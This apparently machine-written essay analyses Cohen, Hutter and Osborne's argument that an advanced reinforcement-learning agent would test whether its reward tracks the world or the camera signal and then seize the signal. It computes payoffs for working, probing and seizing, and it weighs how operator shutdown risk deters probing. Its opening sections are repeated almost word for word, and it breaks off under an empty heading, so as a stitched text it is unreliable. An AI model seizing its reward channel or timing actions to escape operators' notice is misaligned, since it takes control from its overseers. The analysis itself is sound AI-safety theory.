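# How approximate inference changes an agent's handling of rival reward hypotheses

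## Two explanations of the same rewards, and the argument built on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation of its surroundings and a reward. It tries to make its total reward over time as large as possible, but it does not know beforehand how its actions affect the reward and has to learn this as it acts. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter trace this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a succession of patients so as to cure the most of them. In Thompson's problem, giving a treatment is the action and curing a patient is the reward.

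Thompson knew what a cure was, but an agent that receives only numbers must also work out what they measure, and more than one explanation may fit. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) built an argument on one such ambiguity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Reward may indicate some state of the world that the designers care about, or receiving the reward may itself be all that counts. An agent that uses exact Bayesian inference gives every candidate explanation a probability and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, so it would keep both possibilities open. They conclude that such an agent, if advanced enough, would test which explanation is right and then take control of the signal. But exact inference over a rich set of explanations takes far more computation than any machine can do. Any agent that people could build has to approximate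 it, and approximations differ in how they handle a pair of rival explanations.

### The magic box

The argument's central example supposes that the designers have a magic box that displays, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. This assumption sets aside the separate problem of measuring what people want. The designers point a camera at the box, a character-recognition program turns the picture into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent has no ready-made model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

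Typing in "make the world better" instead of using a camera would require a way to turn that sentence into a program that selects actions in the intended way. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen did not call this impossible but knew of no convincing proposal for it. Until someone finds one, the goal has to reach the machine through a physical process, which introduces the ambiguity. That process could be a camera, a feed of economic data or a person typing in how satisfied they are.

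After running for a while, the agent has a record of past rewards and uses it to predict future ones. Under the world hypothesis, reward equals the number the box displays, while under the signal hypothesis, it equals the number the camera reads. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, according to how far the supposed source of reward is from the agent's computation. The signal hypothesis covers a family of hypotheses, since reward might also equal the number sent down the wire after character recognition or the value in some memory cell, but the camera version is enough to show the difficulty.

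An agent sure of the world hypothesis would try to raise the number on the box, which in this example means improving the world. Cohen grants in the interview that it might still seek power to make sure things went well. An agent sure of the signal hypothesis would try to keep the camera reading 1 for as long as possible, and the rest of the world would matter to it only insofar as it affected the camera.

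### Why more data does not help

Write p for the agent's credence in the signal hypothesis, that is, the probability it gives that hypothesis, and suppose for simplicity that the world hypothesis has all the rest. Bayes' rule then takes a convenient form:

new p / (1 − new p) = old p / (1 − old p) × P(data | signal) / P(data | world)

The left side is the posterior odds, which are the odds on the signal hypothesis given the data. They equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. For a run of rewards, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per reward.

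Nothing stands between the box and the camera, so when the box displays 0.73, the camera reads 0.73 too. The world hypothesis and the signal hypothesis therefore both predict a reward of 0.73. They give the same probability to the reward that arrives, so the factor for that reward is 1. The same is true of each later reward, so the product of the factors is 1 however many rewards arrive. If the agent began with p = 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, the odds are still 1 to 4 after ten million rewards.

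The data can rule out other hypotheses. The first reward of 0.73, for example, rules out the hypothesis that reward is the box's number rounded down to one decimal place. A long record may eliminate thousands of rivals in this way and leave the agent very good at predicting its rewards, without changing the odds between these two. A cleverer reader of the record would not notice anything the agent had missed. When one of the interviewers on Hear This Idea asked where the reward was actually coming from, Cohen answered that one should call both accounts equally correct as long as nothing interrupts the channel.

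The two hypotheses fit the history so far equally well, but they disagree about some things that have not happened yet. Suppose the agent holds a card with a 1 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.3. The signal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1, and the world hypothesis predicts 0.3. The agent receives a reward of 1, because its program takes in whatever the camera reads. The world hypothesis could still account for this if the box happened to jump to 1 behind the card at that moment, so allow one chance in a thousand for that. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, and by Bayes' rule the odds on the signal hypothesis go from 1 to 4 to 250 to 1, raising p from 0.2 to about 0.996. (The starting value and the one in a thousand are illustrative.) An accident, such as a reflection on the lens, could also make the camera's reading differ from the box's number, and an agent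 that knew the box's number some other way could learn from the mismatch.

Whenever the box and the camera differ, the reward follows the camera, so a test can count against the world hypothesis but never against its rival. This is what Cohen and colleagues mean when they write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute that.

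### Where the prior odds come from

If the data cannot change the odds, the prior odds matter a great deal. The idealised agents that Hutter and others study base their priors on simplicity. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to a hypothesis that a shorter program can express. Under the usual rule, each additional bit of program halves the weight, so the prior odds between two hypotheses depend only on their difference in length. If the signal hypothesis needs 5 bits more than the world hypothesis, its prior odds are 1 to 32, which is low but high enough for an agent to take seriously. If it needs 100 bits more, they are about 1 to 10^30, and a sensible agent would ignore it. A trained neural network has no such explicit prior, but its inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses over others before it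 sees any data, plays the same role. Cohen and Hutter's informal version of the condition, in The Conversation, is that an agent without "strong innate convictions" about the details of the world should find both possibilities plausible.

Cohen usually contrasts this case with an agent that has only ever played chess. For that agent, the world hypothesis is short: reward comes from winning. To state the signal hypothesis, the agent would have to suppose that there is a planet Earth with a computer that simulates a chess game, and that reward arrives when this computer evaluates the game as won. These extra assumptions don't help the agent play, so they only make the signal hypothesis more complex. Cohen expects the difference in complexity to be so large that even a perfectly rational agent would take the world hypothesis as given and not consider the question.

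By contrast, an agent that works in the real world may already need to understand computers, cameras and how people install them to do its tasks. If so, the signal hypothesis only has to refer to part of a model the agent already has, so the extra length may be small. I think this is the most important step in the argument. An agent that knows a good deal about the world but nothing about its own sensors would fall somewhere between the chess player and the engineer, but the argument doesn't establish where.

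## Two explanations of the same rewards, and the argument built on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying to maximize its total reward over time. At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation of its surroundings and a number, the reward. It does not know beforehand how its actions affect the reward, so it has to find out as it goes. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a succession of patients so as to cure the most of them. In his problem, the actions were the treatments and the rewards were cured patients.

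Thompson knew what a cure was, but an agent that sees only reward numbers must also work out what they measure, and more than one explanation may fit. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) built an argument on one such ambiguity. Reward may reflect some state of the world that the designers care about, or all that counts may be the arrival of the reward itself. An agent that reasons by exact Bayesian inference (it gives every explanation a probability and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in) would keep both possibilities open. They conclude that if the agent were advanced enough, it would test which is right and then take control of the reward signal. But exact inference over a rich set of explanations takes far more computation than any machine can do. Any agent we could build has to approximate it,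 and approximations differ in how they handle rival explanations.

### The magic box

The argument's central example supposes that the designers have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. No such box exists, but assuming one sets aside the separate problem of measuring what people want. The designers point a camera at the box, a character-recognition program turns the picture into a number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent isn't given a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

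In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discussed skipping the camera and typing in "make the world better" instead. Cohen did not call this impossible, but had seen no convincing proposal for turning such a sentence into a program that selects actions in the intended way. Until someone finds one, the goal has to get from the world into the machine through a physical process, such as a camera, a feed of economic data or a person typing in how satisfied they are, and that process introduces the ambiguity.

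After running for a while, the agent has a record of past rewards and needs to predict future ones. Under the world hypothesis, reward equals the number the box displays, while under the signal hypothesis it equals the number the camera reads. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, according to how far the supposed source of reward is from the agent's computation. The signal hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, since reward might also equal the number sent down the wire after character recognition or the value in some memory cell, but the camera is enough to show the difficulty.

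An agent sure of the world hypothesis would try to raise the number on the box, which in the example means improving the world. Cohen grants in the interview that it might still seek power to make sure things went well. An agent sure of the signal hypothesis would try to make the camera read 1 for as long as possible, and the rest of the world would matter to it only to the extent that it affected the camera.

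### Why more data does not help

Write p for the agent's credence in the signal hypothesis, that is, the probability it gives that hypothesis, and suppose for simplicity that the world hypothesis has all the rest. Bayes' rule then takes a convenient form:

new p / (1 − new p) = old p / (1 − old p) × P(data | signal) / P(data | world)

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on the signal hypothesis given the data. These equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. For a sequence of rewards, the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per reward.

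When the box displays 0.73, the camera also reads 0.73, because nothing stands between them. The world hypothesis and the signal hypothesis therefore both predict a reward of 0.73. They always give the same probability to the reward that arrives, so the factor for that reward is 1. Every later factor is 1 for the same reason, and so is their product. If the agent began with p = 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 4, the odds are still 1 to 4 after ten million rewards.

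The same data can still rule out explanations other than these two. For example, a reward of 0.73 rules out the hypothesis that reward is the box's number rounded down to one decimal place. A long record may eliminate thousands of rivals this way and leave the agent very good at predicting its rewards, without changing the odds between the two. A cleverer agent would find nothing more in the record to separate them. When an interviewer on Hear This Idea asked where the reward was actually coming from, Cohen answered that one should call both accounts equally correct as long as the agent never interrupts the channel.

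The two hypotheses fit the history so far equally well, but they predict different rewards in some situations that have not happened yet. Suppose the agent holds a card with a 1 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.3. The signal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1, and the world hypothesis predicts 0.3. The agent receives a reward of 1, because its program takes in whatever the camera reads. The world hypothesis could still explain this if the box had jumped to 1 behind the card at that moment; suppose the chance of that is one in a thousand. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, the odds go from 1:4 to 250:1, and p rises from 0.2 to about 0.996. (The starting value and the one in a thousand are illustrative; the rest follows from Bayes' rule.) An accident could have a similar effect. If a reflection on the lens made the camera misread the box, an agent that knew by some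 other route what the box displayed could learn from the mismatch.

Whenever the box and the camera differ, the reward follows the camera, so a test can provide evidence against the world hypothesis but never against its rival. Cohen and colleagues mean this when they write that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied its designers, and no observation can refute that.

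### Where the prior odds come from

If ordinary data cannot change the odds between the two hypotheses, the agent's prior matters a great deal. The idealised agents that Hutter and others study favour simpler hypotheses. Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to a hypothesis that a shorter program can express. Under the usual rule, each additional bit of program halves the weight, so the prior odds between two hypotheses depend only on their difference in length. If the signal hypothesis needs 5 bits more than the world hypothesis, its prior odds are 1 to 32, which is low but still high enough for an agent to take seriously. If it needs 100 bits more, the odds are about 1 to 10³⁰, and a sensible agent would ignore it. A trained neural network has no such explicit prior, but its inductive bias, a preference for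 some hypotheses over others before it sees any data, plays the same role. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter put the condition informally, writing that an agent without "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world should find both possibilities plausible.

Cohen's usual contrast is with an agent that has only ever played chess. Its world hypothesis is short because it says only that reward comes from winning. To state the signal hypothesis, the agent would have to suppose that there is a planet Earth, that a computer there is simulating a chess game, and that reward arrives when this computer evaluates the game as won. None of this helps the agent play, so all of it counts as extra length. Cohen expects the difference in length to be so large that even a perfectly rational agent would assume the world hypothesis and spend no time on the question.

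By contrast, an agent that works in the real world may already need to understand computers, cameras and the way people set them up. If so, it can state the signal hypothesis with little more than a pointer to one part of its existing model, and the extra length may be small. Much of the argument's force depends on this step, which leaves a wide range of intermediate cases unresolved. For example, it is hard to say where between the two cases an agent would fall if it knew a good deal about the world but almost nothing about its own sensors.

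The same tie appeared in earlier work. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that runs in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its rewards. The agent might suppose that it receives the reward the operator gives, or that it receives the reward the computer has stored. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, models of both kinds can be equally accurate, so the agent's prior is meant to separate them. It favours models in which the outside world does not change during an episode, and an agent that believes such a model expects to gain nothing from schemes outside the room.

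One of the interviewers proposed making the signal hypothesis less likely by holding up a sheet of paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that telling the agent this also requires a channel, perhaps a button. The signal hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera reads, so long as nobody presses the button", which fits all the observations and is only slightly longer. Enough interventions of this kind might make the hypothesis so long that the agent never considers it. Cohen did not know whether that was practical and wanted someone to find out.

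### The assumptions

Even if two explanations fit an agent's past rewards equally well and both are reasonably likely, the agent won't necessarily use the card to test them. Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions about an agent that plans over the long term in an environment it has to learn about, and they use four of these to conclude that it would run the test.

The agent must be able to think of the signal hypothesis in the first place. They assume that a sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment, the origin of its reward included, at least as well as a human does. Cohen's illustration in the interview is an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well it has to spend the early rounds guessing what earns points, check the guesses, and use the remaining rounds to exploit what it found. (Some researchers deny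 that trained agents aim at reward at all, which is a dispute of its own.)

The agent must also plan rationally about what it doesn't know, weighing the value of learning something against what it must give up to learn it. It should not test its two hypotheses if it thinks one is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards. It should test them if they are comparably plausible, the test requires little sacrifice, and it has a long future ahead. Cohen notes that rational planning of this kind is a real assumption, having designed a theoretical agent that violates it, but expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

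The next condition is that the agent's prior has no large inductive bias against the signal hypothesis. The agent can think this hypothesis is less likely than not, but it must not dismiss it out of hand, as the chess player would.

Finally, the agent must be able to experiment without giving up much reward. Holding up a card sacrifices almost none, and Cohen thinks that a clever agent with many possible actions can usually find a similar experiment. A chess program, which can only choose among twenty or so moves, would struggle to use them to test its operators. A myopic agent, which cares only about its next few rewards, would not see a test as a small sacrifice, since even a short experiment would use up much of the time it cares about.

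If the assumptions so far hold, the agent runs the test, finds that the world hypothesis fails, and turns its attention to the camera if doing so brings more reward. The last two assumptions lead from there to catastrophe. One is that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, including lasting control of its reward. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent, such as humanity, wherever winning is possible.

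### Where approximation comes in

The agent in the 2021 paper uses exact inference. Cohen and colleagues call it extremely intractable because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many other models of the world. They hope tractable approximations will follow, so it matters which of the assumptions could fail merely because an agent's inference is approximate.

The assumption that experiments take little effort seems to hold under approximate inference, because the effort of holding up a card to a camera depends on the physical setup and hardly at all on how the agent computes. The last two assumptions, about what power an agent can gain and whom it can beat, concern its abilities more than its method of inference.

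The assumption about generating hypotheses is more open to challenge because it covers only thinking of an explanation, not keeping it. For an exact Bayesian agent, a hypothesis that starts with some probability and fits the evidence as well as its rival never loses probability relative to that rival. An agent that can hold only one model, or ten, may think of the signal hypothesis and later drop it without seeing any evidence against it.

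Losing it would also make the planning assumption fail, even if the planner were flawless. Information has value to an agent only if the agent is unsure of something. A planner that receives p = 0 from the rest of the system will correctly calculate that the card is a waste of time. If it receives p = 1, it will also have no reason to use the card, and may go straight for the camera.

Approximate inference can also introduce bias by acting as an unstated second prior. If the method can represent one hypothesis more easily than the other, or tends to find one sooner, the agent's effective odds may be far from those that exact inference would give. There is no general reason for this shift to favour the box hypothesis.

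As long as both hypotheses predict the same rewards, an agent that has dropped one of them scores just as well in its ordinary work as an agent that kept both. For this pair, that weakens a possible defense of Cohen's argument, which is that an agent that loses track of live possibilities will do badly in unfamiliar settings and so never count as sufficiently advanced. The agent might still keep both hypotheses if it had learned a general habit of keeping options open from other ambiguities where doing so helped, but it is far from obvious that this habit would extend to the box and the camera.

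Cohen maintains that the argument holds equally well whatever kind of function approximation (fitting an adjustable function, such as a neural network, to data) does the inference, and counts this as a strength. Cohen was replying to DeepMind researchers who had reviewed a number of arguments about how advanced AI could go wrong. They agreed that the generality was partly a strength, but they also considered it a weakness that the paper gives little detail on how people are likely to build such agents, which leaves it unclear which assumptions would hold for systems developed from current machine learning. If an agent's inference is only approximate, does it stay uncertain enough to run the test? If not, does it work on the box, or interfere with the camera without testing anything? No published experiment seems to answer these questions by following an agent from the tie through the test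 to the camera, so any answer has to combine known results about particular methods with what can be derived from the example of the box.

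## When an exact Bayesian agent works, probes or seizes

We can work out how likely the signal hypothesis has to seem before an agent tests it by putting illustrative numbers on the box example. Suppose the agent reasons exactly and has 100 steps left. If it keeps working at its task, it earns a reward of 0.8 a step, or 80 in all, under either hypothesis. If it seizes the signal, taking lasting control of what the camera sees at the expense of the task, it earns 95 if the signal hypothesis is true and 0 if the world hypothesis is true. (For example, it might spend five steps taking over and then earn 1 on each of the rest.) The agent can also probe first by holding up the card, which reduces its total reward by 1 and reveals which hypothesis is true. It then chooses whichever option earns more.

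With p as the agent's credence in the signal hypothesis, the expected values are:

work = 80

seize = 95p + 0 × (1 − p) = 95p

probe = 95p + 80(1 − p) − 1 = 79 + 15p

Probing beats working when 79 + 15p > 80, which means p > 1/15 (about 0.067). Seizing at once beats probing when 95p > 79 + 15p, which means p > 79/80 (0.9875). The agent probes when p is between those two values.

| p | Work | Probe | Seize at once | Best choice |
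|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80 | 79.3 | 1.9 | Work |
| 0.1 | 80 | 80.5 | 9.5 | Probe |
| 0.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 47.5 | Probe |
| 0.9 | 80 | 92.5 | 85.5 | Probe |
| 0.99 | 80 | 93.85 | 94.05 | Seize |

At p = 0.1, the agent thinks the world hypothesis is nine times as likely as its rival, so seizing without probing first would be a very bad bet. Probing is still worthwhile, because the agent expects a 90% chance of losing 1 and going back to work and a 10% chance of ending up 14 ahead, for an average gain of 0.5.

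But the 0.1 describes the agent's uncertainty about a fact that is already settled. If reward is in fact whatever the channel delivers, the card can only come out one way, and an agent that probes will go on to seize. The agent expects to be back at work soon, but an engineer who knows the wiring can predict that it won't be. For the designers, 1/15 matters far more than 0.9875, because an agent at p = 0.06 works for all 100 steps, while an agent at p = 0.07 ends up in control of the camera. If no probe were available, the agent would not seize until p passed 80/95, or about 0.84.

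The result changes little if the probe is slightly unreliable. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 1,000, the card raises p from 0.1 to about 0.991, which is high enough for the agent to seize.

### What the test is worth

Decision theorists call the gain from learning something before choosing, rather than choosing now, the value of information, an idea that goes back to Ronald Howard in 1966. In the example, an agent with p below 0.84 would otherwise work, so learning the truth raises its expected reward from 80 to 80 + 15p, a gain of 15p. A probe that uses up c units of reward is therefore worthwhile when p exceeds c/15. Above 0.84 the agent would otherwise seize, and the information is worth 80(1 − p), which falls to zero as p approaches 1. The value peaks at about 12.6, where the two formulas meet, so no agent in this position would give up more reward than that for a probe.

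The value of information is never negative before subtracting what the agent gives up to get it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) proves this by noting that, whatever the agent learns, it can still pick the option it would have picked anyway, so its best choice afterwards is at least as good on average. The benefit comes entirely from being able to change course, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that more information does nothing for a policy that does not adapt to it. An agent bound to keep working whatever the card showed would lose 1 by looking at it and gain nothing.

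I. J. Good published this result in 1967. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists its conditions and known failures. One condition is that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The result can also fail when other people respond to the agent's search for information.

That second problem seems quite likely here, because operators may notice a machine holding a card in front of its own camera. Suppose they switch it off for good with probability q, so that it earns nothing more. At p = 0.1 the probe is then worth (1 − q) × 81.5 − 1, which exceeds 80 only if q is below about 0.6%, so a 1% chance of being switched off would keep this agent working.

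Shaiderman and Solan (2026) describe a different limit in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*. Their decision maker tracks a moving target, such as a submarine, by guessing its position each day and learning only whether the guess was right. More days of observation can make the final guess worse, because the target has also had longer to move unpredictably. Whichever of the two hypotheses about the box is true stays true, so this limit would matter only if the designers kept changing how reward reached the agent, making its test results out of date.

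### Why a small credence is enough

Using the card gives up 1 unit of reward however long the agent will run, but the possible gain from seizing grows with the number of steps left. Suppose seizing takes five steps and then earns 1 a step. With N steps left, it earns N − 5 if the signal hypothesis is true, against 0.8N for working, so the gain is 0.2N − 5. The agent probes when p exceeds 1/(0.2N − 5). For 100 steps this gives the same 1/15 threshold as before. The threshold falls to about 0.5% for 1,000 steps and about 0.05% for 10,000. With 25 steps or fewer, seizing earns no more than working, so no credence would justify the probe.

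The earlier differences in program length affect how many steps the agent must have left before it will probe. With a difference of 5 bits, which makes p = 1/33, the agent would not probe with 100 steps left but would with more than 190. At odds of a billion to one it would need about five billion steps, and at 100 bits no realistic lifetime is long enough.

If the operators may shut the agent down for probing, though, a longer future increases the possible loss along with the possible gain. The agent risks all its future reward of 0.8 a step to gain 0.2 a step. Over a long run, probing is worthwhile only if p is more than roughly four times q, however many steps remain. A tiny credence is therefore enough only if the probe is safe for the agent and sacrifices little reward.

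Ordinary work doesn't change p, and the agent's threshold rises as it has fewer steps left. So if the difficulty of the probe and the payoffs stay fixed, an exact agent will probe at the first opportunity or not at all. An agent that had long worked honestly could still start probing if the probe became easier, for instance because someone gave it a robot arm.

### How a planner takes the probe into account

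To value the card correctly, a planner has to take into account that it will know more afterwards. Bayes-adaptive planning does this by including the agent's beliefs in the state it plans over. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) traces the framework to Bellman and Kalaba in 1959 and to Martin in 1967. An ordinary planner's state might be "100 steps left, nothing in front of the camera", to which a Bayes-adaptive planner adds "and p = 0.1". Holding up the card then leads to a state with p = 1, worth 95, with probability 0.1, and to a state with p = 0, worth 80, with probability 0.9. The average of these, minus 1 for holding up the card, is 80.5. The planner needs no separate curiosity bonus, because the values of the later states already include the value of learning.

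Lidayan and colleagues give an example that closely resembles the box. A caterpillar hatches on a weed that yields 21 units of food a step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of yielding 150 units a step and otherwise yields nothing. Each trip between the plants loses the caterpillar 5 units, and it discounts future food by a factor of 0.95 per step. Staying on the weed is worth 420. Moving to the bush and remaining there regardless is worth only 280, but checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth about 600, so checking is the best plan. With these payoffs, staying on the weed becomes the better plan if the caterpillar is more impatient, with a discount factor below about 0.82.

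*Tree Exploration for Bayesian RL Exploration* (2009) identifies two reasons exact Bayesian planning is hard to compute. There may be no compact way to write down the agent's current belief, and the planner has to consider a tree of every belief the agent might later hold. An agent with three actions and ten possible observations at each step faces 30¹⁰⁰ possible histories over 100 steps. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012), Guez, Silver and Dayan avoid searching the whole tree by sampling possible worlds and simulating what would happen in each. They prove that their method converges to the optimal policy, but only given infinite samples.

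Bayes-adaptive planning is intractable in general, but some problems are easier than others. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) measures planning difficulty by how hard it is, in the worst case, to gather enough information to remove the agent's uncertainty. The box is easy by this measure because one card is enough to tell the two hypotheses apart. An agent that already considers both hypotheses needs to look only one informative action ahead, so general intractability is a weak reason to expect it to overlook the card. The difficulty of representing the beliefs in the first place seems to be a more serious obstacle.

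### When Bayesian agents look for information

Exact Bayesian agents do not automatically explore. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of one that has to explore early in its life but stops permanently if it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets no reward. By then, success is too unlikely to justify the reward the agent would give up by trying again.

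The prior can also rule out exploration from the start. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior, under which the agent is nearly certain that departing from a given policy will bring it no further reward. As long as the policy yields reasonably high reward, the agent never explores and so never discovers its mistake. Even with exact inference, an agent that held this belief about touching its camera would leave the camera alone at p = 0.1, because it would expect the probe to lose it almost all future reward.

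Designers sometimes reward an agent for gaining information. In the example, a bonus of just over 0.55 for using the card would make an agent at p = 0.03 probe, even though probing lowers its expected reward before the bonus is counted. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) studied how such bonuses affect an agent's total reward. They found that when the reward function is fixed, seeking information for its own sake loses reward, because the bonus fades faster than the agent's errors about value and the agent can settle on the wrong action. Rescaling the bonus fixes this, but the resulting guarantee is no better than that of a method that explores only where its value estimates are uncertain. The bonus has an advantage when someone chooses new goals based on the agent's data. The agents in the paper are unsure how the world responds to actions rather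 than what reward measures, so the result applies to the box only by analogy.

The kind of bonus also matters. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine that can either reveal whether an alarm will ever ring or show an endless stream of random digits and colours. Agents that maximise a reward for surprising observations always choose the random display, which teaches them nothing. A reward for the total reduction in uncertainty instead favours a fully exploring policy wherever one exists, if there are finitely many possible worlds and each has a nonzero prior probability. The box meets the condition on the prior if p is neither 0 nor 1.

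An agent may also come to value information without anyone designing it to. Cohen said on Hear This Idea that developers could build such planning in or stumble on it by searching through policies. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) offers some support from small experiments. Rentschler and Roberts trained a language model purely to maximise reward on a game with three levers whose payoffs stayed fixed for a random number of rounds. When the payoffs lasted 30 rounds on average, the model explored and scored 0.70, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. When they lasted one round, or when the model's memory was very short, it scored close to 0. The model kept exploring in this game even when training counted only the current round's reward, so short-sighted training may be a less reliable protection than the arithmetic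 above suggests. But the model had practised on many games in which exploring led to more reward, which is different from testing its own reward channel for the first time.

### Where approximation can enter

An approximate agent could depart from the exact one in its credence, in its plan to learn or in its final choice.

Suppose exact inference would give p = 0.1. If the approximation gives 0.05 or 0, the agent works, which by the exact agent's estimate loses only 0.5 out of 80.5. If the approximation gives 1, the agent seizes at once. The exact agent would value seizing at 9.5, but it would actually earn 95.

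An agent with the right credence may still fail to plan for learning. If its planner assumes that its beliefs won't change, it expects to keep working after the card and values the probe at 79. It then works at any p up to 0.84, seizes above that, and never probes.

Even with perfect estimates, the choice depends on the rule that turns these values into an action. An agent that ranked actions by their worst case would prefer work, at 80, to the probe, at 79, for any p below 1. Errors in the estimates can also matter. At p = 0.1 the probe leads by only 0.5 in expected value, so a one per cent error in either estimate could reverse the decision. Once the card has shown the signal hypothesis to be true, seizing leads by 15 and a small error no longer matters.

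Errors can also combine. Suppose an approximation inflates p from 0.1 to 0.9. An agent that takes future learning into account still probes, because it values probing at 92.5. An agent that treats its beliefs as fixed values seizing at 85.5 and working at 80, so it seizes at once.

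## Agents that keep one best-fitting world model

The simplest way to approximate a posterior is to keep its highest point and throw the rest away. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation does this by choosing the hypothesis h with the largest value of

P(data | h) × P(h)

that is, the likelihood times the prior. Bayes' rule would also divide by the overall probability of the data, which takes a sum over every hypothesis and accounts for much of the expense of exact inference. The divisor is the same for every hypothesis, so it can't change which one wins, and a MAP agent never computes it. The agent ends up with a point estimate, a single model with no record of how close the runner-up came.

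### The box example with one model

The planner treats the leading hypothesis the same way whether it has 51% of the probability or 99.9%. In the box example, the agent therefore rounds its credence p to 0 or 1. If p is below 0.5, it values working at 80, probing at 79 and seizing at 0. If p is above 0.5, it values them at 80, 94 and 95. In both cases, probing is worth 1 less than the best option because the agent gives up 1 unit of reward for the card.

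| Credence p | Exact agent | MAP agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/15 | Works | Works |
| 1/15 to 0.5 | Probes, then seizes | Works |
| 0.5 to 79/80 | Probes, then seizes | Seizes without probing |
| Above 79/80 | Seizes without probing | Seizes without probing |

(The exact agent seizes after probing because reward in the example really does follow the camera.)

At credences between 1/15 and 0.5, the approximation makes the agent safer. The agent skips a test that would have led it to the camera, losing at most 6.5 units of reward by the exact agent's estimate. This range widens when the agent has more steps left. With 10,000 steps left, an exact agent runs the test at a credence of about 0.0005, while the MAP agent's threshold stays at 0.5.

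When p is between 0.5 and 79/80, both agents end up in control of the camera, but the MAP agent does so by making a reckless bet. At p = 0.51, seizing has an expected value of about 48, compared with 80 for working. The bet succeeds only because of how the designers wired the camera.

The designers also lose a warning. Operators who noticed the card might have time to intervene before the takeover began, but the MAP agent never gives them that chance. The absence of a card shouldn't reassure them either. If an exact agent has long had a safe and easy probe and has not used it, its credence must be below about 1/15, whereas a MAP agent that has never probed could have a credence of 0.01 or 0.49.

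An accident could then make the agent switch hypotheses. Suppose the agent is at p = 0.2 when a smudge on the lens produces a reward five times as likely under the signal hypothesis. The odds go from 1:4 to 5:4, and p rises to about 0.56. An exact agent would respond by testing further, whereas the MAP agent goes straight from working to seizing.

An agent that refuses to probe may still be keeping track of the alternatives. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter note that a pure Bayesian agent would gain from experimenting with control of its reward, and they propose an agent that judges each action by the worst forecast among its plausible models. That agent also declines the probe, so below 0.5 it behaves just like the MAP agent. Above 0.5, it still includes the world hypothesis among its plausible models and keeps working. Cohen and Hutter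 call their reasoning on this point informal and do not claim it is conclusive.

### How the tie hands the choice to inductive bias

Because the two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the MAP agent picks whichever had the higher prior. Under the program-length prior, the signal hypothesis has p = 1/3 if it is one bit longer than its rival, so the agent works, and p = 2/3 if it is one bit shorter, so the agent seizes. An exact agent would probe in both cases. It would stop probing only if the signal hypothesis were nearly 4 bits longer, and would seize at once only if it were more than 6 bits shorter. A difference of a bit or two could come just from the choice of programming language used to measure length.

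A MAP agent's behavior also depends on how finely it divides its hypotheses. Suppose the world hypothesis has a probability of 0.4 and three versions of the signal hypothesis (the camera's reading, the number on the wire and the value in memory) have 0.2 each. The three versions total 0.6, but the world hypothesis is the most probable single hypothesis, so the agent works. If it treated the three versions as one hypothesis, it would seize. An exact agent adds up the probabilities, so the grouping doesn't affect it.

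A similar tie arises in neural networks. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define a network's prior over functions as the chance that random weights, the network's adjustable numbers, produce each function before training. They then consider only functions that fit the training data without error. These all have a likelihood of 1, so any difference between their posterior probabilities comes from the prior. For a network that has to predict rewards, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights therefore set the prior that breaks the tie, as program length does for AIXI.

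### One learned reward predictor

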